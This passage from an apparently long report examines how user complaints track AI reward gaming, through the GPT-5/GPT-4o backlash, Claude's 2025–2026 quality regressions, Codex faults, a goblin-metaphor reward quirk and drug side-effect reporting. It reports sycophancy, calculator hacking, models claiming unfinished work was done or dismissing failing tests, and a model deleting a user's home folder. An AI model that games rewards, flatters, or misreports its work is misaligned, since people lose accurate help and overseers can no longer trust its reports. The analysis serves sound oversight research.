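Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are sound and 40 are gamed, and that raters notice and reject 24 of the gamed ones, a noticing rate of 60%. If training then halves the rejected answers to 12 and leaves the others unchanged, 28 of the remaining 88 answers are gamed. Gaming has fallen from 40% to 32% of answers, but the noticing rate has also fallen, from 60% to 43%, so complaints would fall faster than gaming.

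Gaming spreads only if the model gains more from it than from honest work. People may prefer the gamed answer, as Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery. Or the task may be so hard that honest attempts usually fail visibly, while a convincing fake succeeds. Suppose that training also doubles the number of gamed answers that raters accept, from 16 to 32. Now 44 of 104 answers are gamed, so the prevalence has risen from 40% to 42%. Raters notice only 12 of the 44, or 27%, so the developer would receive fewer complaints even though the model games more.

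None of the experiments shows with real people that training on approval makes gaming both more common and harder to see. Wen and colleagues found that human evaluators noticed wrong answers less often, but the share of wrong answers hardly changed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw harmful behavior go from rare to common, but their users were simulated, and how often those users noticed it depended on the researchers' instructions. OpenAI measured how common calculator hacking was in real use, but not how many users noticed it. Each part of the claim is well supported, but the claim as a whole remains an inference.

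The selection depends on the rater and the user sharing a blind spot. If a company uses a grader that checks whether the booking succeeded or runs hidden tests, a false claim of success gets no reward. Collecting ratings after the flight would also help. The noticing rate can recover if users learn what to look for, as some did with stock praise. Calculator hacking suggests that an automated grader may not prevent the problem. If one rewarded GPT-5.1 for opening the web tool, it didn't check what the model did with the tool, which the user missed too.

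A developer could check whether its users are noticing a smaller share of the model's errors by repeating Wen and colleagues' test at each release. It would give similar groups of people tasks with known answers and enough time to work as they normally would, then record what share of the model's wrong answers they caught. If that share fell, the developer would have reason to distrust a drop in complaints. The test would miss a shortcut like GPT-5.1's, though, unless the answer key also covered how the model reached its answer.

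## GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o: complaints about a change of tone

Complaints can also increase when a model games its reward less. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which an April update had made heavily flattering. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic by OpenAI's measurements, but so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

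### From the launch to the retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT's model menu. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). With GPT-5, a component called a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length for each request (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025).

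*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that complaints quickly filled the thread when Sam Altman held a question-and-answer session about the launch on Reddit. One Reddit user compared the loss to "killing a friend of millions of users", according to TechRound's *Did Sam Altman remove ChatGPT 4o*. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described people mourning models they had used as therapists and friends.

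Over the first weekend, OpenAI let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. On August 12 he gave all paying customers access by default and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back.

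OpenAI then announced a "warmer and friendlier" version of GPT-5 on August 15 that would use phrases such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025). Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI did not explain how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. The warmer tone also drew complaints. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer protested that "Great question!" had started to appear in answers.

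On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some users disputed this reasoning. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports that one argued usage had fallen only because OpenAI had put GPT-4o behind a paywall and made another model the default. This objection has some merit, because if the 0.1% refers to all users and 5% of users pay, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o still did so each day.

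OpenAI did not reverse the decision this time. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that campaigners were still asking for the model in October 2026. Some wanted OpenAI to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. GPT-4o remained available to software developers, but OpenAI will end that access on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

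### Measured sycophancy fell

OpenAI published sycophancy measurements on launch day in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). During training, it had scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, where lower means less sycophantic. OpenAI also audited a random sample of the fast model's answers in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

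OpenAI gave only the relative change in sycophancy, so the share of sycophantic answers before or after is unknown. The company had also trained the model on a sycophancy score. If the training and test graders were similar, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what the grader could detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry that training against sycophancy makes it subtler, but acknowledges that the change was a large short-term improvement.

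Human judges found a similar drop. Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, paid 490 people to compare the two models in 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as dating or venting after a bad day. The evaluators didn't know which model was which. They reported some problem with sycophancy in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5. They could only mark flattery they recognized, so the result doesn't settle the worry about subtler flattery, but it makes it very likely that obvious flattery had become much rarer.

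OpenAI did not publish the number of thumbs-down ratings or support messages from that week, so the evidence that complaints rose comes from public posts. An example with invented numbers shows how total complaints could rise even if flattery fell. Suppose flattery falls from 10% of answers to 3%, and one flattering answer in 100 leads to a complaint about flattery. Those complaints fall from 0.10% of interactions to 0.03%. If complaints about coldness, errors and the missing model raise the background rate from 0.50% to 0.90%, the total complaint rate rises from 0.60% to 0.93%. A developer who used the total to track gaming would conclude that gaming had increased by about half, when it had fallen by 70%.

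### What the #keep4o posts were about

Researchers have studied posts on X by protesters using the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, dated August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and labeled it with any of ten codes. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to label them. About 40% of the posts in Wu's set with enough text to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each of these could be labeled with up to two reasons.

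| Subject | Lai: share of all posts | Wu: share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment, trust or emotional support | 27% | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of answers | not counted | 30.6% |
| Loss of choice, or users' rights | about 45% (23% in explicit terms) | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | not counted | 28.2% |
| Help with work and other tasks | 3.7% | 11.4% |

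Lai reports that 13% of posts expressed "instrumental dependency", meaning reliance on the model as a tool. But the counts for individual codes suggest that most of these posts were about feeling valued or understood, and only 55 of the 1,482 posts (the 3.7% in the table) concerned productivity. Lai does not publish the share of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, so the table's figures for it come from the accuracy statistics for a word-matching tool that Lai checked against the human labels. The 45% includes posts that only described the change as sudden.

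Lai also used the word-matching tool to test whether losing the choice turned private disappointment into protest. Posts that the tool flagged for loss of choice used the language of rights more often than other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but did not use the language of grief and friendship significantly more often. This suggests that the anger about choice was partly separate from the attachment. The result is fragile because the tool found only about a tenth of the posts that the human readers had identified. The word list may also explain part of the link, since "choice" was one of the words that counted as rights language.

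Wu's categories make it hard to separate tone from substance, because one category covers both the style and the quality of GPT-4o's answers. The labels are also provisional. On a sample of 200 posts, Cohen's kappa between a human coder and the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons.

Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's collection, and the accounts in Wu's averaged almost ten posts each. Both researchers searched for a hashtag demanding the return of GPT-4o. People who were only annoyed by GPT-5's mistakes had little reason to use it, and people who liked GPT-5 had even less. The percentages therefore reflect a campaign to bring back GPT-4o, and the mix of complaints that OpenAI received through its own channels could be quite different.

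### Tone, faults and lost choice

The posts fit at least three explanations: users disliked GPT-5's tone, GPT-5 had real faults at launch, or users were angry that OpenAI had taken away a choice.

The best evidence about tone is Surge AI's blind comparison. The evaluators were not reacting to the loss of GPT-4o, did not know which model they were reading, and used both models directly rather than through the router. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. This is weaker evidence than the "clear preference" Surge AI describes. The gap is roughly 408 conversations against 366, and if people had no preference overall, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

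In Surge AI's detailed ratings, evaluators found that both models sounded robotic in over half of their responses, but GPT-4o did so less often, and they found its casual phrasing more natural. One evaluator wrote that GPT-5 satisfied a need for logic but not a desire for connection. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes research on attachment as a basis for reading the #keep4o protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Grief can't explain the evaluators' preferences, because the answers they compared were unlabeled.

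Complaints can be one-sided even when users' preferences are evenly split. People who preferred GPT-4o had lost it and said so, while those who preferred GPT-5 already had what they wanted and had less reason to write to the company.

Altman also said that a fault in the automatic switcher had made GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Users who wrote that the new model seemed less intelligent than the old one could therefore have been right. They could not easily tell what had gone wrong, and Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

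Apart from the router, OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic, the share of factual claims with errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast model than for GPT-4o, and 44% fewer of its responses contained a major error. A language model with web access graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with 75% of its judgments.

Factual accuracy does not measure creative writing, however, and some posts in Lai's collection complained that GPT-5 was less creative. According to ABP Live, Altman later admitted that writing had declined in GPT-5.2 because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and math. Some complaints that looked like nostalgia may have described a real loss of quality.

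*GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that Altman admitted abruptly removing the older models was "a mistake", which supports the third explanation. The timing of the posts fits too. Posting surged when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August and peaked around the retirement in February 2026. OpenAI had dealt with the launch fault long before then, so that fault can't explain the February peak. But the retirement took away both the choice of model and GPT-4o's tone, so the peak doesn't show which loss people minded more.

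Users could also lose control over which model answered them, even when the one they preferred was still available. In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. About 8% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about interventions of this kind, including changes to settings and safety mechanisms.

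### Separating tone from substance

Within about eight days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, repaired the router and made GPT-5's tone warmer. If complaints fell afterwards, nobody could tell from the total number which change had helped. A developer that wants to learn from complaints should make such changes one at a time where it can, or introduce each to a random subset of users.

Sorting complaints by content is the easiest method, and Lai and Wu both did a version of it. A developer could keep separate counts for "too cold", "wrong answer" and "give me back the old model". It should not discard complaints about tone as background, because the users who objected to ChatGPT's flattery in April were also complaining about tone, and they were reporting gaming. The direction of the complaint matters, because a real reduction in sycophancy would probably make "too flattering" rarer and "too cold"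 more common.

The developer could also change the tone without changing the model. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If the company had given the new prompt to a random half of users, any difference in complaints would have come from the prompt, because both halves would have had the same model and menu. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. The company would also need to audit the responses to both halves for sycophancy, since a prompt that asks for warmth may also produce flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement separately in their experiments.

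A similar experiment could isolate the anger about losing the choice of model. The developer would switch everyone to the new default but leave the old model in the menu for a random half. Comparing complaints from the two halves would show how much the removal added, although people who lost the old model might become angrier if they read online that others still had it.

Blind comparisons like Surge AI's remove the effect of the announcement and the missing menu, but the two models still differ in more than tone. Outsiders can't repeat Surge AI's comparison exactly, because on February 17, 2026, OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o it tested. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a permanent copy of the later ChatGPT version to developers.

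The remaining method is to compare outcomes that don't depend on whether users liked the answer, such as OpenAI's counts of factual errors and sycophantic answers. In October 2025, OpenAI added a measure for conversations with people in distress. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of its desired behavior after an update. OpenAI defined that behavior itself, but user approval could not improve the score.

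OpenAI trains GPT-5's router partly on when users switch models and which answers they prefer, along with measured correctness. A user who switches models after a correct answer because it seemed cold may therefore count against the router's choice.

These measures also do not show that complaints about coldness were mistaken. Surge AI's evaluators often marked down both models for offering solutions, sometimes as bullet points, to someone who only wanted to vent. Those answers could be accurate and free of flattery and still not be what the person wanted.

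## Claude's quality drops of 2025 and 2026: complaints with other causes, and slow ones

The complaints about GPT-5 followed a change that OpenAI had announced, so their cause was clear. In August 2025, and again in March 2026, many Claude users began to report worse answers, and Anthropic took weeks to find the cause. The users were right both times, and Anthropic traced the problem to its servers in 2025 and to the software around the model in 2026. The extra complaints therefore belong to the background rate b, even though some describe behavior that looks like gaming.

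### Three server bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
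- On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code.
- On August 25 or 26 (the post-mortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each next word. It exposed an old fault in the compiler, the program that prepares the model's calculations for the chip, and the likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes that it may also have reached Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

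Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 0.50% of interactions normally lead to a complaint, and that sending a request to the wrong server adds 5 percentage points to the chance of one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the total complaint rate rises from 0.50% to 0.54%. A developer could easily miss that if the rate normally varies by a tenth of its value from week to week. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the rate would reach 1.30%.

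By late August the reports had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Complaints spiked on August 29, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine server change. On September 9 Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its public status page, that it had found and resolved two separate issues. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

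About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. This can happen even when only a small share of requests is misrouted. Someone who sends 45 messages, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. But the errors were not spread evenly, because once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had long runs of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their public reports contradicted each other even though both groups described their own experience accurately.

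Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In its status log, however, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs, and complaints about Opus 3 led it to undo the faulty code for that model as well.

The evidence for the causes varies in strength. For the compiler fault, Anthropic's engineers wrote a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 and undid the change there only as a precaution. Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders can't check this.

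### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The second episode involved Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes it to three changes the company made, and says that developers using the models directly through the API were unaffected.

The first change was a response to earlier complaints. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code to high reasoning effort, which makes the model think longer before it acts. Some users complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had scored only slightly worse in its tests and was much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company raised the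 default again. People who stayed on medium did not necessarily prefer it. One programmer wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that he had lost about a day's work before he learned that the default had changed.

The second change, which Anthropic shipped on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users reported that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

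The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

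That 3% drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or say how much their scores vary by chance. If it ran 20, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models dropped, but the evidence for the caching bug is much stronger, since engineers found the faulty code.

At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the users' complaints through staff use or testing. Many employees used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm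 the cause.

The post-mortem also calls sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the post-mortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic's tests apparently underrepresented how some of its heaviest users work.

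Outside measurements gave mixed results. The Fortune report *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. It also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence for or against a fault in Claude Code, particularly if Veracode tested the models without it.

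### The AMD report: one engineer's logs

The best-known complaint of the second episode came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She posted it on Claude Code's public issue tracker on April 2, according to *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?* (workmanshit, 2026). She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She added that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026).

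The data behind the complaint came from the logs of one engineer, who published the analysis under his own account. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude itself analyze 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). The main findings were about how carefully Claude prepared its edits:

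| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The report blamed a reduction in how much Claude reasoned. It also pointed out that the decline coincided with the period between March 5 and 12 when Anthropic gradually stopped showing users the model's reasoning.

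Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed part of this on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that a model analyzing logs without visible reasoning may conclude that there was none. This is a fair objection to the claim about the display, but it doesn't affect the counts of files read and edited, which don't depend on whether the reasoning was visible. The report found a real change at about the right date but attributed it to the wrong cause, since Anthropic had lowered the default effort on March 4, a day before it began hiding the reasoning.

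Anthropic's account does not fully explain the logs either. Files read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.8 by the middle period and then to 2.0. About four-fifths of the fall had therefore happened by the middle period, and only the last four days of that period came after the March 4 change. The ratio fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week. Cherny gave February 9 as the release date of Opus 4.6 and of a new default, adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. Anthropic's post-mortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes. The engineer later wrote on Hacker News that he used maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If he had done so all along, neither of the two changes Cherny named could explain his results, but he may have adopted these settings only after the quality fell.

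The logs also have problems. The 6.2% baseline from the first period is 72 of only about 1,160 edits, while each later period has more than 14,000 edits. The engineer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to more than five or ten in March, across more projects. A script that he wrote to catch Claude stopping early or disowning failures fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but he had written the phrases it looks for in response to specific failures, so a low count in earlier sessions was to be expected. The report also claims that requests rose 80-fold from February to March, but its February count of 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts cannot be complete, because every prompt needs at least one request.

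A count of complaints would include Laurenzo's post only once, which understates its influence. The Hacker News thread about the issue collected 1,309 points, and several news outlets covered it. On April 6 Cherny replied that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers, and on April 7 the company restored that default for everyone. The timing suggests that the post mattered, though Anthropic credits feedback from "more customers" and doesn't mention the post.

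An expert with months of logs can show that something changed and roughly when, which thousands of thumbs-down ratings may not. But someone who runs dozens of agents on graphics drivers is a very unusual customer, so his data can't show how many others had the same trouble, however much weight a developer gives his report.

### Shortcuts that need not be gaming

Many of the complaints sounded like reports of gaming, and by symptom alone they would be grouped with hard-coded tests and false reports of success. Users said that Claude picked the simplest fix over the right one, announced that unfinished work was done, and dismissed failing tests as someone else's problem. The causes Anthropic found were a lower effort setting, a bug that erased the model's reasoning, and a limit on the length of its answers, none of which involves a training signal.

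The two explanations can overlap, because a model that learned in training to claim success too early may do so more often when it has less room to reason. A product change can therefore raise the prevalence of gaming, p, as well as the background rate. One commenter on Hacker News suspected that training had pushed Opus too hard to finish and move on. Anthropic's post-mortem does not report whether such shortcuts became more common, and no one can tell from the logs whether a shortcut came from a learned habit or a shortage of reasoning.

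A comparison could distinguish a habit from training from a fault in Claude Code. The habit would be in the model's weights, so it should appear wherever people use that model, whereas the fault should disappear when they reach the same model by another route. Anthropic says that the API was unaffected, which suggests that the software was at fault. But a Hacker News user in the same discussion wrote that Claude models had become unusable for him in a different coding tool that had hardly changed. One person's impression is weak evidence, but anyone could have tested this properly by giving the API the same tasks every week and keeping the results.

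Server faults also tend to start and stop on particular dates. The Thai characters stopped when Anthropic undid the configuration change. Behavior learned through reward gaming usually appears with a new model, when much else has changed too, and often lasts until the next model.

### Complaints about OpenAI's models

Codex users complained of a similar decline in autumn 2025. *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, mixes claims that the agent had become almost unusable with reports that it hung and questions about whether the service was down. On October 31, Tibo (2025) published the results of OpenAI's investigation in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. The team found no single large cause and blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged.

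That investigation missed at least one fault, which a user found. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), a developer's own account, traces a performance problem to a security step that Codex had run at every start since the October 1 release. He posted the cause on January 8, 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. It is unclear how many of the autumn complaints this fault explains, but the finding of no single cause was evidently provisional.

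A few complaints can be enough to prompt an investigation when the harm is obvious. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, according to a statement by the company's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most cases occurred when people ran Codex with full access to their computer and without its protections. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder for temporary work and deleted the real one by mistake. The noticing rate was close to 1 because a missing home folder is hard to miss. Sottiaux called the deletion an honest mistake and gave no indication that training had rewarded it.

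In another case, the cause was a training reward. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models began using goblins and gremlins as metaphors in their answers. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. That personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as in all other answers. The other third came from users who had never chosen it, because later training had spread the habit.

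This was gaming, though a harmless kind, because the metaphors scored well without improving the answers. OpenAI writes that the habit crept in gradually and that no failing test revealed it. A single goblin seemed charming, but the company became concerned as more employees reported them. OpenAI removed the personality in March 2026, about four months after GPT-5.1 came out.

### How long each fault lasted

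The dates in these accounts allow a rough comparison of the lag between each change and the response to it. The table marks any stage for which a developer gives no date.

| Fault | Took effect | First reports | Investigation opened | Cause found | Fixed | Days from start to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests to wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | early August | late August | by Sept 4 | Sept 4 (everywhere by Sept 18) | 30 (44) |
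| Claude: corrupted output | Aug 25, 2025 | not given | late August | by Sept 2 | Sept 2 | 8 |
| Claude: compiler fault | Aug 25 or 26, 2025 | not given | late August | by Sept 12 | Sept 4 (Haiku 3.5), Sept 12 (Opus 3) | 9–10 (17–18) |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Mar 4, 2026 | soon after | early March | not given | Apr 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | not given | already open | by Apr 10, after more than a week | Apr 10 | 15 |
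| Claude Code: length limit | Apr 16, 2026 | not given | already open | by Apr 20 | Apr 20 | 4 |
| Codex: start-up step | Oct 1, 2025 | not given | by Oct 31 | Jan 8, 2026 | Jan 9, 2026 | 100 |

Roughly three weeks of the first bug's 30 days passed before Anthropic began to investigate, while the reports still looked like ordinary complaints. Anthropic took even longer to reverse the lower effort setting, although it had chosen that setting deliberately and started looking into complaints within days. It knew what it had changed but was not yet convinced that the change was a mistake. The two shortest lags, 4 and 8 days, were for faults that appeared when an investigation was open or about to open. By comparison, OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after about three days.

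Outages get a much quicker response than drops in quality. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic began investigating errors across its products at 14:21 UTC and had applied a first remedy by 14:41, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage*. The complaint site Downdetector had collected more than 11,000 reports by 14:47. On November 27, the company deployed a fix six minutes after its first notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). These times leave out any delay before the company posted a notice, but that delay is far too small to explain the difference between minutes and weeks. Monitoring systems catch outages without any complaints, whereas a worse answer produces no error for them to detect.

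### What makes the lag longer

Partial rollouts are one reason, because each fault reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the total complaint rate moved little and at odd times. Anthropic now plans to introduce risky changes gradually, which could make this worse, but recording who has received each change helps. In the invented example above, people whose requests went to the wrong server complain at a rate of 5.5%, against 0.5% for everyone else. Comparing the two groups makes this elevenfold difference obvious, but it almost disappears in the combined rate of 0.54%.

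Symptoms are also a poor guide to causes. In 2026, three unrelated changes all led users to complain that Claude had become worse, while one bug led to two different complaints, about forgetfulness and about usage limits. A support team that sorted messages by topic would have sent the complaints about usage limits to the billing team. In 2025, Anthropic saw different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like random decline.

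Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users' privacy, but they also keep engineers from examining the sessions they need to reproduce a bug. Cherny therefore asked people on Hacker News to run Claude Code's bug command and post the resulting ID, and one user replied with five IDs. Anthropic says that reports sent through the feedback command, and specific examples that others could reproduce, finally allowed it to find the problems of 2026.

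The company also could not connect the negative reports it saw increasing online in 2025 to any particular deployment. If every complaint were labelled with the model, software version, server type and settings behind the answer, an analyst could compare complaint rates across them. The compiler fault would have shown up as a rise in complaints on one kind of chip. Ratings and bug reports can carry such labels, though social media posts can't, and no one has to read the conversation to use them.

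Some complaints arrive late because nobody is watching the model work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that people working with Claude directly can see and correct a drop in quality, while in automated pipelines it goes unnoticed until several tasks later. As more work runs unattended, users will probably notice a smaller share of these faults.

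A company's first response can suppress complaints too. Nolan reports that Anthropic initially implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One customer, Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai, wrote that such replies make people question the quality of their own work. This self-blame lowers the reporting rate r just when the developer most needs reports.

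## Drug side effects and city repair requests: how voluntary reports become estimates

Drug regulators and city governments also rely on voluntary reports of problems, and both need to know how many problems occur. Researchers have measured how many drug side effects go unreported and how report counts change for reasons unrelated to a drug's safety. Research on repair requests for New York's street trees has produced a way to estimate the reporting rate from the reports alone.

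### What a side-effect report contains

When someone falls ill after taking a medicine, the patient, a relative, a doctor or a pharmacist can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because the reports come in without anyone searching for cases. In the United States, the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must normally forward the ones they receive. On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved its drug reports from its FAERS database to a new system, AEMS, which it is building to cover every product it regulates. Its older databases together handled about 6 million reports a year, according to the FDA's announcement.

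The FDA defines an adverse event as any medical problem that occurs in a person taking a drug, and an adverse reaction as one that the drug caused. The reports record adverse events. One report may list five drugs and three symptoms without linking any drug to any symptom, and the FDA does not verify the reporter's suspicion about which drug was responsible.

The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that adverse event reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events". Incidence is the share of people taking a drug who develop a given problem over some period. To calculate it, the FDA would need to know how many people took the drug, how many cases went unreported, and which cases the drug caused.

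Widely used drugs collect more reports simply because more people take them. The FDA therefore sometimes divides the number of reports by a measure of use, such as prescriptions dispensed, and calls the result a reporting ratio. This ratio resembles the complaint rate c, except that an AI developer can count its own interactions. In its guide for staff, the FDA (2024) cautions that the reports and the prescription figures come from different sources, and that the prescription figures are national estimates. The United States has no complete record of drug use across hospitals, clinics and pharmacies.

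The reporting rate is unknown and varies. The FDA says time on the market and publicity both affect it.

To establish the cause, FDA reviewers examine each case individually. They check whether the problem began after the patient started the drug, went away when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient restarted it. They also consider the patient's other illnesses and medicines. Researchers have proposed several standard procedures for this judgment, but nobody has validated one. A single well-documented case can still be enough if the event is rare and drugs usually cause it.

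An invented example shows how much these unknowns matter. Suppose the FDA has 50 reports of liver injury in patients taking a drug. If people report one case in five, there were 250 cases, and if they report one in fifty, there were 2,500. If 100 of the patients would have had a liver injury anyway, the drug caused either 150 cases or 2,400, a sixteenfold difference.

### How many side effects go unreported

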